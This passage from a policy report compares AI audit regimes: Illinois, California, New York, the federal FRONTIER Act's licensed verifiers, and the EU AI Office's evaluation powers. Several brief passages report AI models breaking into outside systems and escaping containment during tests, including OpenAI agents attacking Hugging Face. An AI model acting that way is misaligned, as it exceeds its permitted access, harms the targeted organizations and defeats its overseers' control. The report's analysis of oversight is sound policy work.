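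According to the committee's analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. The analysis does not list either company among SB 813's supporters. Anthropic argued in 2024 that governments and companies should learn what to test by trying out a system of third-party testing. By June 2026 it wanted binding rules because it believed the severe risks had arrived. Its proposal goes further than the Illinois Act. An independent evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and publish an adequacy assessment, which would review the developer's risk report and state any disagreement about the level of risk.

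The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. Its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) argues that California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before approving organizations to do it. The law requires neither a minimum level of experience for an IVO nor independent validation of its methods, so a state designation could make a weak auditor look credible. The group would rather rely on international standards and on companies' own risk management and impact assessments.

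The alliance also fears that the court clause will make voluntary audits compulsory in practice, because companies will buy them in case they are sued. It wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. It also points out that nobody knows how a standard becomes "identified" under the law. This criticism is fair, because the amendments removed the commission that would have written the standards but kept the clause that gives them weight in court.

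The alliance's criticism of IVOs' qualifications applies more strongly to Illinois, where developers can choose an auditor that no public body has vetted. But waiting for the profession to mature also has a drawback, because auditors learn by auditing and few companies will pay for audits until they have to. Illinois has limited the risk by starting with compliance, which existing audit firms partly know how to check. Because auditors need no state appointment, Illinois also avoids the queue that formed for European medical devices, but it gives up an early check on auditors' competence.

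### New York's bill and Virginia's study

*S. 10373* (2026), a New York State Senate bill introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes on May 15, would amend the RAISE Act to require a yearly outside review. Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any reviewer without a financial stake in them. From 2029, they would have to choose one accredited by the state office that administers the RAISE Act. That office would set how much access reviewers get, and could withdraw accreditation and restrict reviewers from moving to jobs with developers.

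Like the Illinois audit, the review would test compliance, but it would be more demanding in some ways. The reviewer would identify parts of the framework that were too vague to check, and assess whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the findings. The reviewer, not the developer, would publish the summary within 60 days. State officials could inspect the full report. The bill went to the Senate's technology committee, and no further action is on record. It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it.

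Virginia's original bill would have had a state technology agency license IVOs, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026). The version that passed, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), instead has a legislative commission study whether such a system is feasible, what it would cost and whether measurable indicators of risk exist. It does not create auditors or require anyone to use them. The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026.

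### The states compared

| State | Duty to audit | Who approves auditors | What is judged | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |
| California (SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405) | None for frontier developers | The Government Operations Agency: criteria for IVOs by 2028, registry by 2029 | Risks, if a company hires an IVO; compliance with state law in covered audits | Frameworks and reports on new models; no duty under SB 813 to publish findings |
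| New York (RAISE Act) | None | Nobody | No outside audit | Frameworks and reports on new models |
| New York (S10373, not passed) | Yes, every year | A state office, from 2029 | Compliance with the framework, its clarity, redactions and public statements | The reviewer's summary, within 60 days |
| Virginia (study only) | None | Nobody yet | No outside audit | No audit results |

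## How would a federal license for auditors work in the United States?

Illinois lets a developer hire an auditor that no public body has vetted, and that auditor checks only compliance. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a similar audit. It would also require the biggest developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe are good enough, a stricter audit that no state requires.

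### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would have required twice-yearly audits of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It also covered workforce training, AI literacy and cybersecurity, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. In return for the new federal duties, it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

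House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. The Institute for Law & AI called it a true compromise, meaning that "everyone hates it". In 2025, Obernolte had supported a proposal to block most state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place, so accepting real federal duties was a substantial concession. The institute opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

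The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

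On September 16, ten House members, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged House leaders to act on AI legislation immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

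### Who would need which audit

The FRONTIER Act covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Illinois. It sorts them by revenue and by spending on AI development, both totaled over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Outside review |
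|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A compliance audit every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus an adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO at least every six months |

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of the Heron model, had revenue of $0.5 billion, $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion in the past three years and spent $12 billion on AI. Its revenue totals $5.5 billion, so it is a very large developer and needs both reviews. A company below the lower tier needs neither, but it must still publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents.

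The low revenue threshold would cover many start-ups that Illinois leaves out because they have billions from investors but few sales. However, a company that spent $20 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would still need no outside review, because the requirement applies only to companies that meet both conditions. This is odd in a bill that requires IVOs to assess the internal use of models.

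Federal officials could raise all these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. They would have to take account of advances in efficiency, which tend to make it cheaper to train a model with a given capability. If a dangerous model needed only 10²⁵ operations to train, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

The yearly federal compliance audit closely follows Illinois's, and the auditor needs no license. The federal auditor would have the right to examine systems and question staff as well as read documents. But it would check only whether the developer follows its own safety framework, while the Illinois auditor also checks whether the framework covers the topics listed in the law. For example, Larkfield's framework leaves out cyberattacks, and a federal compliance auditor would have no duty to object.

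### Getting and losing a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. This official would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them
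- how it would keep its methods up to date
- the qualifications of its staff, and any subcontractors it would use.

The government would define the goal and let applicants propose the methods, much as Hadfield and Clark recommend for private regulators. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise the Under Secretary on whether to grant or revoke a license.

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses meet the bill's safety standard. No applicant could promise this if the wording is read literally, because an IVO can recommend a correction but cannot make the developer carry it out. Officials would probably have to settle for a plan that is good at finding problems.

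The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The rules would require IVOs to disclose their funding and revenue and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. However, the developer would choose its IVO, and the bill provides no other source of fees. Because there are only a handful of very large developers, an IVO could depend on one or two clients for most of its income. The bill bars compliance auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, but leaves the equivalent rule for IVOs to the regulations.

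Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813 and could itself become an IVO, calls the federal bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) considers the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The bill partly addresses the concern about records by requiring developers and IVOs to keep each assessment and its supporting material for five years, but its section on IVOs does not tell developers what to record as they train and test a model.

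The bill includes something like the surprise back-checks in Gujarat. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but would not be required to. If officials used this power often and gave the work to a different IVO, a lenient auditor would run a real risk of exposure.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence for any of these reasons:

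- The IVO's plan is materially misleading.
- The IVO departs from its plan so far that it can no longer do its job.
- The IVO loses its independence from the industry.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- The IVO fails to carry out its legal duties.
- A model it verified turns out not to meet the safety standard. The IVO keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the developer failed to make it.

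The last ground gives IVOs a reason to report faults even when a client would rather they did not. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable fault so they can point to a warning if something goes wrong.

The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. This rule should prevent a queue like the one for European medical devices, though licensing a single small IVO could trigger the duty for every very large developer. The executive branch could also keep the duty from ever taking effect by never granting a licence. Even without deliberate delay, assessments might not become compulsory until about two years after the bill passed.

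Because a government official would grant the licenses, the bill avoids one argument made against the accounting oversight board, which is that Congress gave public power to a private body. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal under the bill, so a new administration could quickly make the licensing stricter or more lenient. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

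### What the IVO could see, and when it must raise the alarm

An IVO could demand unredacted records, access to staff and systems, and any other information it reasonably needs. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to disclose any material limit on its access in its report.

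The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. It must also send a supplementary report within seven days of determining that new information, such as the discovery of a new capability, invalidates an earlier conclusion. This is similar to Brundage and colleagues' proposal that findings have expiry conditions.

If an IVO concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order to restrict the model. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches that conclusion, so an IVO that wanted to avoid a confrontation could delay the referral by continuing to test. The bill defines an imminent risk only as one that is "present or impending", which leaves IVOs to decide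 how close the danger must be.

### One assessment, day by day

Suppose an IVO finishes its assessment of Larkfield on March 1. It recommends that Larkfield add cyberattacks to its framework, review threats monthly instead of quarterly, and block users who repeatedly try to get past Heron's safeguards.

- **Day 0 (March 1).** The IVO sends its report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larkfield cannot soften the text before the government sees it.
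- **By day 14 (March 15).** Larkfield tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do. It accepts the first two recommendations but refuses to block users, because it expects to lock out legitimate security researchers.
- **Within seven days of the reply (by March 22).** The IVO gives Larkfield a signed opinion on whether this is enough. It concludes that it is not.
- **By day 30 (March 31).** Larkfield files a post-assessment report with the Under Secretary, which includes the framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary of the assessment and a redacted copy.

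Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted to receive reports, can challenge redactions that seem too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to review the redactions and may read the full report. Illinois has no comparable process.

The public would learn what the IVO recommended on March 1 but might not learn that it found Larkfield's response inadequate. The duty to publish covers the original assessment but not the later opinion, and under the bill, material that the Under Secretary receives is exempt from freedom of information requests. This omission is serious because the opinion may be the most useful part for a customer or an insurer.

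Larkfield's refusal would not by itself lead to a fine either. The bill requires a developer to answer the recommendations but does not directly require it to follow them, though the licensing regulations could specify when a developer must correct a problem. The IVO's findings might still help someone who later sues Larkfield.

Missing a deadline is easier to punish. If Larkfield published its summary and redacted report 45 days late, each day would count as a separate violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million, for a total of up to $45 million, or about 1.3% of its latest yearly revenue. If it also filed the post-assessment report 45 days late, the maximum would double. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The US attorney general or a state attorney general who has opted in could bring the case, and either could also ask a court to order compliance.

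### Why auditors would be almost immune from lawsuits

If a catastrophic risk from a model causes harm, the FRONTIER Act would protect any IVO that was licensed when it assessed the model from nearly all lawsuits. No one could sue the IVO for property losses. People who were seriously injured, or the representatives of those injured or killed, could sue only for "willful misconduct", a term taken from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that law, misconduct is willful only if someone acts intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knows there is no justification and disregards an obvious danger.

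The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. They could not obtain the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had a chance to ask a federal court to dismiss the case. An IVO that had complied with the law and the Under Secretary's guidance would win automatically.

There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability. A catastrophe under the bill can involve more than $1 billion in damage, which would bankrupt a small testing firm, and few insurers would cover a risk that nobody can estimate. Without a limit on liability, the most careful firms might decline the work. An IVO that fears a lawsuit might also write vague conclusions that are hard to hold against it.

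But the bill protects IVOs more than this argument requires. An IVO that carelessly skipped an important test would owe the victims nothing. A cap on damages, or a duty to carry a fixed amount of insurance, would protect a small firm from ruin and still make it pay something for negligence. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine, although general federal laws against false statements could apply. The main penalty for a bad IVO would therefore be the loss of its license.

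Liability alone has a weak record of keeping auditors honest, so giving it up would matter less if officials regularly repeated the IVOs' work. Victims could still sue the developer, because the bill does not give developers the protection that California's SB 813 originally offered them.

### Could an auditor apply the safety standard?

Everything an IVO does depends on whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do, then in the simplest case the standard is:

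*B* > *p* × *H*

Suppose Heron will bring its users $20 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible misuse is a biological attack that kills 100,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, which is close to the figures US agencies use, the harm is $1 trillion. Heron passes if the probability of the attack is below 2%. If the attack could instead kill 10 million people, the harm is $100 trillion and the probability must be below 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

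The IVO has no reliable way to measure either probability. Testers got past Heron's safeguards in three of 200 attempts, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they could produce the pathogen, and how much Heron would add to what they already know. Two competent IVOs could reach estimates that differ by a factor of 100. The benefits are also hard to predict for a model with thousands of uses, and a security specialist has no particular skill in estimating them.

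The FDA also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a drug, but it does so for a particular disease, with trial results on both the benefits and the risks. It mostly asks whether the same patients will gain more than they lose, whereas an engineered virus could kill people who have never used Heron.

The formula also has consequences its drafters may not have wanted. A more profitable or useful model may be more dangerous and still pass. If Heron's benefits rose from $20 billion to $200 billion, the acceptable probability of the smaller attack would rise from 2% to 20%. The standard also does not require a developer to add a cheap safeguard that would reduce the risk further. If Heron already passed, Larkfield could refuse to spend $1 million on a measure that halved the chance of an attack. Courts in negligence cases usually consider whether a precaution would have cost less than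 the harm it could be expected to prevent, which is a better test for an auditor of safeguards.

Still, a standard that required zero risk would ban every frontier model, and IVOs could apply this standard in clear cases. If tests show that a model cannot help with weapons, large cyberattacks or escape from human control, its benefits will almost certainly outweigh its catastrophic risk. No plausible benefit would outweigh the risk of a model that gives working instructions for a pandemic virus to anyone who asks. The difficult cases are capable models with good but imperfect safeguards, for which an assessment would matter most.

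The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to replace the calculation with specific tests and limits. Those regulations would matter more than the wording of the standard. Without such tests and limits, an IVO would base its conclusion on its own guesses, and the Under Secretary would struggle to show that it deserved to lose its license. One disaster would not prove the IVO wrong, because an event with a probability of one in 1,000 sometimes happens.

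### What would happen to the state audits?

The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office, in a document released with the draft, said the bill would federalize those laws and that state attorneys general would still enforce them.

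The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It bars states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. New York City's audits of hiring software could continue because they concern discrimination by employers.

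Whether Illinois can keep its audit depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. If "new" refers to obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, Illinois could keep its audit. If it refers to obligations beyond those in federal law, Illinois would lose any part of its audit that goes further. The bill bans states from "enforcing" such rules as well as "adopting" them, which suggests that Congress means to cover existing laws, and the sponsors want uniform standards instead of a patchwork. A court would therefore probably find that federal law displaces at least part of the Illinois audit, but the text is too unclear to be certain.

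A similar federal audit would replace the Illinois audit for most developers that Illinois covers, but there could be a gap between the two. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, while the federal compliance audit begins a year after the bill becomes law. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, Illinois could lose its audit before the first one began in January 2028, and developers would not need a federal audit until July 2028.

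California's voluntary IVO scheme would probably survive, since it does not require developers to do anything. Its registry, which places duties on auditors, might also survive. New York could no longer pass its proposed yearly review. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

The argument for preemption is stronger for audits than for many other AI rules. Developers sell the same model in every state, and separate audits of the same safety framework for Illinois, New York and California would take up scarce experts' time without finding many more faults. Commerce Department officials can also consult government weapons scientists, which a state agency cannot easily do. Obernolte argues that developers need clear rules and that the bill focuses on the largest developers.

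Opponents can point out that the states acted first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as "laboratories of democracy" that are trying different approaches to AI, and the federal compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. Permanent preemption would end most of these experiments before any frontier developer had undergone a compulsory audit. Under the draft's three-year limit, Congress would at least have had to look at the results before extending preemption.

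The more serious danger is that preemption takes effect but federal oversight does not. If the Under Secretary licensed no IVOs, very large developers would never need an adequacy assessment, and no state could require one instead. Congress could avoid this danger and keep the benefits of a single standard by preempting each type of state audit only once its federal equivalent had begun.

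## What can the EU's AI Office do to examine a model?

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, test it or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses. It cannot require developers to get its approval before releasing a model. The frontier laws of Illinois, California and New York do not let officials test a model.

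### Why one office supervises the models

National authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, such as hiring software. For general-purpose models, Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. The reason given in the Act's recitals is the need to pool expertise. A developer usually supplies the same model in all 27 member states, so separate national evaluations would mostly repeat each other, and few national authorities could hire enough people to run them. Having a single enforcer also stops developers from basing themselves in the country with the most lenient regulator.

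The Office also enforces the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for systems that a company builds on its own model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Central enforcement exposes the Commission to political pressure. The Commission also negotiates trade for the whole EU, so a foreign government that dislikes a decision about one model can threaten retaliation elsewhere. Tech Policy Press reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

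### From informal talks to fines

The Office prefers to begin with informal talks about how a developer assesses and limits risks. It may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The mildest formal power is to request documents. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can ask developers for the documentation they must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a violation.

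A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such a request by giving reasons. Under Article 90, the panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and the panel cannot open an evaluation itself.

*Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, for instance after an alert from the panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then run the tests itself or have outside experts run them.

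After an evaluation, the Commission can request changes under *Article 93*. It can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", which gives the Commission wide discretion. If a developer offers commitments during talks with the Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

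A developer that ignores these requests can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Article 101 allows fines when a developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on models, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a request for measures. Larkfield, which had revenue of $3.5 billion in its latest year, could be fined up to $105 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

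### Can the Office block a release?

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The Office should therefore know that a powerful model is coming, but it does not license models, so the developer can release the model without waiting for a reply.

The Commission can order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. If a developer had followed every rule and still built a dangerous model, the Commission would not have that evidence and would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

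The power to order interim measures comes from the Commission's own procedural rules, and it may not survive a legal challenge. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argues that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems and that the Commission cannot give itself powers beyond those in the Act. The argument is serious because the Act authorized the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a temporary ban is neither an evaluation nor a fine. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it request a permanent withdrawal, so a temporary restriction is a smaller step.

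CCIA Europe also complains that developers have no right to a hearing before an interim measure. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex, partly addresses this by giving developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, an authority must normally hear a company before acting, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

The Act's section on general-purpose models does not let the Commission search a developer's offices, although the Digital Services Act lets it search those of large platforms. If a developer refuses to open its systems, the Commission can fine it and act against the sale of its model in Europe.

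### How an evaluation would work

The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on July 20. The regulation took effect on August 10, eight days after the enforcement powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

To examine a model, the Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. The simplest kind is through an application programming interface (API), the channel that ordinary software uses to send requests to a model. The Commission can also ask for:

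- the source code
- the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which determine how it behaves
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running
- any access that the developer's own employees have.

The access must suit the evaluation's purpose, and the developer may not hinder the work with technical restrictions. These requirements go well beyond what Illinois promises its auditors.

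The Commission can choose experts from a standing list that it draws up after a public call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's normal procurement procedure. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and it must check at least the past 12 months for contracts between the expert and any developer. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert.

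An expert who works for the Commission has less reason to please the developer than an auditor the developer hires. The Gujarat experiment suggests this difference matters. Some incentive remains, though, because the expert may hope for a later contract or job with a developer.

CCIA Europe objects to appointing members of the scientific panel to examine models, because the panel also warns the Office about risks. An expert could help write an alert about a model and then accept a contract to check whether the alert was right. The final regulation still allows this, but the Commission could avoid the problem by choosing panel members who did not work on the alert.

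If the Commission is considering a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply and can request more time. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting supporting evidence. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Normally, only the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted file, and they may not share what they read with the developer. The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

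### What changed from the draft

The Commission published a draft in March 2026, which PPC Land (2026) describes article by article. The final version gives developers somewhat more protection but keeps nearly all of the Commission's powers.

| Subject | Draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Objections to an expert | No formal procedure | The developer can submit reasons, and the Commission may end the appointment |
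| Experts' outside interests | No duty to declare them | Each expert must make a declaration |
| Records of the Commission's access | The Commission may have logging disabled and removed | The Commission may have logging disabled |
| Closed cases | The Commission may reopen them "at any time" | It may reopen them by a decision, with examples of valid grounds |

CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to reply, or up to two months in complex cases, and for a formal right to object to experts. The new right to object is weak, since a developer can have an expert removed only if its objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. The regulation also cites the wrong paragraph when it describes these objections, apparently by mistake.

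The two sides disagree more sharply about the rule on logging. A developer that can see the Commission's questions in its logs could adjust the model to pass. But CCIA Europe points out that the Act requires developers to protect their most powerful models from theft, and that logs are part of that protection. An unlogged account with access to the weights would be very attractive to a spy. The Commission could reduce both risks by having someone other than the developer keep the logs, or by testing in a closed environment, as CCIA Europe suggests.

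The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the broad access, the rule on logging and the interim measures. Its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), also made seven recommendations.

Uuk's most detailed recommendation concerns experts' conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, but so few people can evaluate frontier models that an equally strict rule might leave almost nobody to appoint. Uuk therefore suggests letting experts come straight from AI developers until August 2028 if they cut their current ties. After that, anyone with a conflict of interest involving any developer in the previous 12 months would be ineligible. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after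 an appointment before working for a developer. The final regulation requires the declarations of interest that Uuk wanted but not the waiting period.

It also leaves out Uuk's proposal that the Commission publish a summary of each evaluation. A bank that wants to build on a model would be entitled to see a summary of an Illinois audit, but it might never learn that the AI Office had tested the model, let alone what the Office found.

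Several other recommendations had little effect:

- **Interim measures.** The Commission can still order them only before it opens formal proceedings. Uuk saw no good reason for this limit, since a danger could become clear in the middle of a long investigation.
- **Complaints.** A company that builds products on a model can report the developer, but the regulation does not expressly keep its identity secret. Uuk fears that the developer could retaliate by raising its prices or cutting off access. The Commission has promised to treat complaints confidentially.
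- **Continuing violations.** The regulation mentions penalties that grow until a developer complies, but neither it nor the Act sets the amount or explains when the Commission can impose them.
- **Time for testing.** The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation.
- **Safeguards.** Uuk wanted an explicit right to test a model both with and without its safeguards. The final text does not mention this, though experts with access to the weights could often remove the safeguards themselves.

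### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Commission's evaluations are meant for cases where other information is insufficient. For routine testing, the EU relies mainly on developers. The AI Act requires them to evaluate any model with systemic risk, but it does not require them to involve outsiders. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does require outside involvement.

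Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the code, which the Commission received in July 2025. PPC Land reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it, while Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, called for independent experts to assess both risks and safeguards throughout a model's life, but only "as appropriate". The final code requires a narrower assessment but gives developers less discretion over whether to get one. Besides running their own evaluations, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. These evaluators do not have to judge the developer's whole safety case. The AI Office can do that itself, since signatories must send it a report on each model, normally by the time of release.

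Under one of two exceptions, a developer may skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant tests or create a new way to cause harm. A smaller, cheaper version of Larkfield's Heron might qualify, but a successor that answered more of the virology questions correctly probably would not.

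The other exception applies if a developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 working days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could realistically fail to find evaluators in such a small field, but it could also cause that failure by offering them too little time or money, so the Office would need to ask what terms it had offered.

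Signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free use of the model after release, including versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who publish their findings responsibly. These evaluators can catch problems that appear only after release. However, the developer chooses both these evaluators and those it appoints to test the model before release, so the usual doubts about auditors chosen by the company apply to most outside testing in Europe.

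### The first four months

The AI Office began enforcement with a small team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Both numbers are far below the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues thought a large country might need. By early August, the scientific panel had held its first meeting, and the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on model testing and other matters.

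The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how some leading developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The Euractiv article, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

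These requests are a step before a possible formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). They followed a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

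In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The investigation consisted of requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report. The Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Neither report describes an evaluation under Article 92 or proceedings for a fine. If the companies' answers are also insufficient, the Office will have grounds for an evaluation.

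Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models were being tested when they escaped. A developer could argue that the Act's exclusion for research before release applies. That argument is weaker for a model already on the European market, and Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. Even if an escaped model had never been released, the Office could treat the incident as evidence of how well the company controls the models it sells.

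SaferAI is one of the groups behind an open letter urging the Office to use its powers early. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Questionnaires are a sensible start for a small office with many companies to supervise, but they show only what developers are willing to write down. The Office's main advantage over US state regulators is that it can check those answers against the model.

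For models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This later deadline will matter less as newer models replace them.

### Foreign developers and foreign audits

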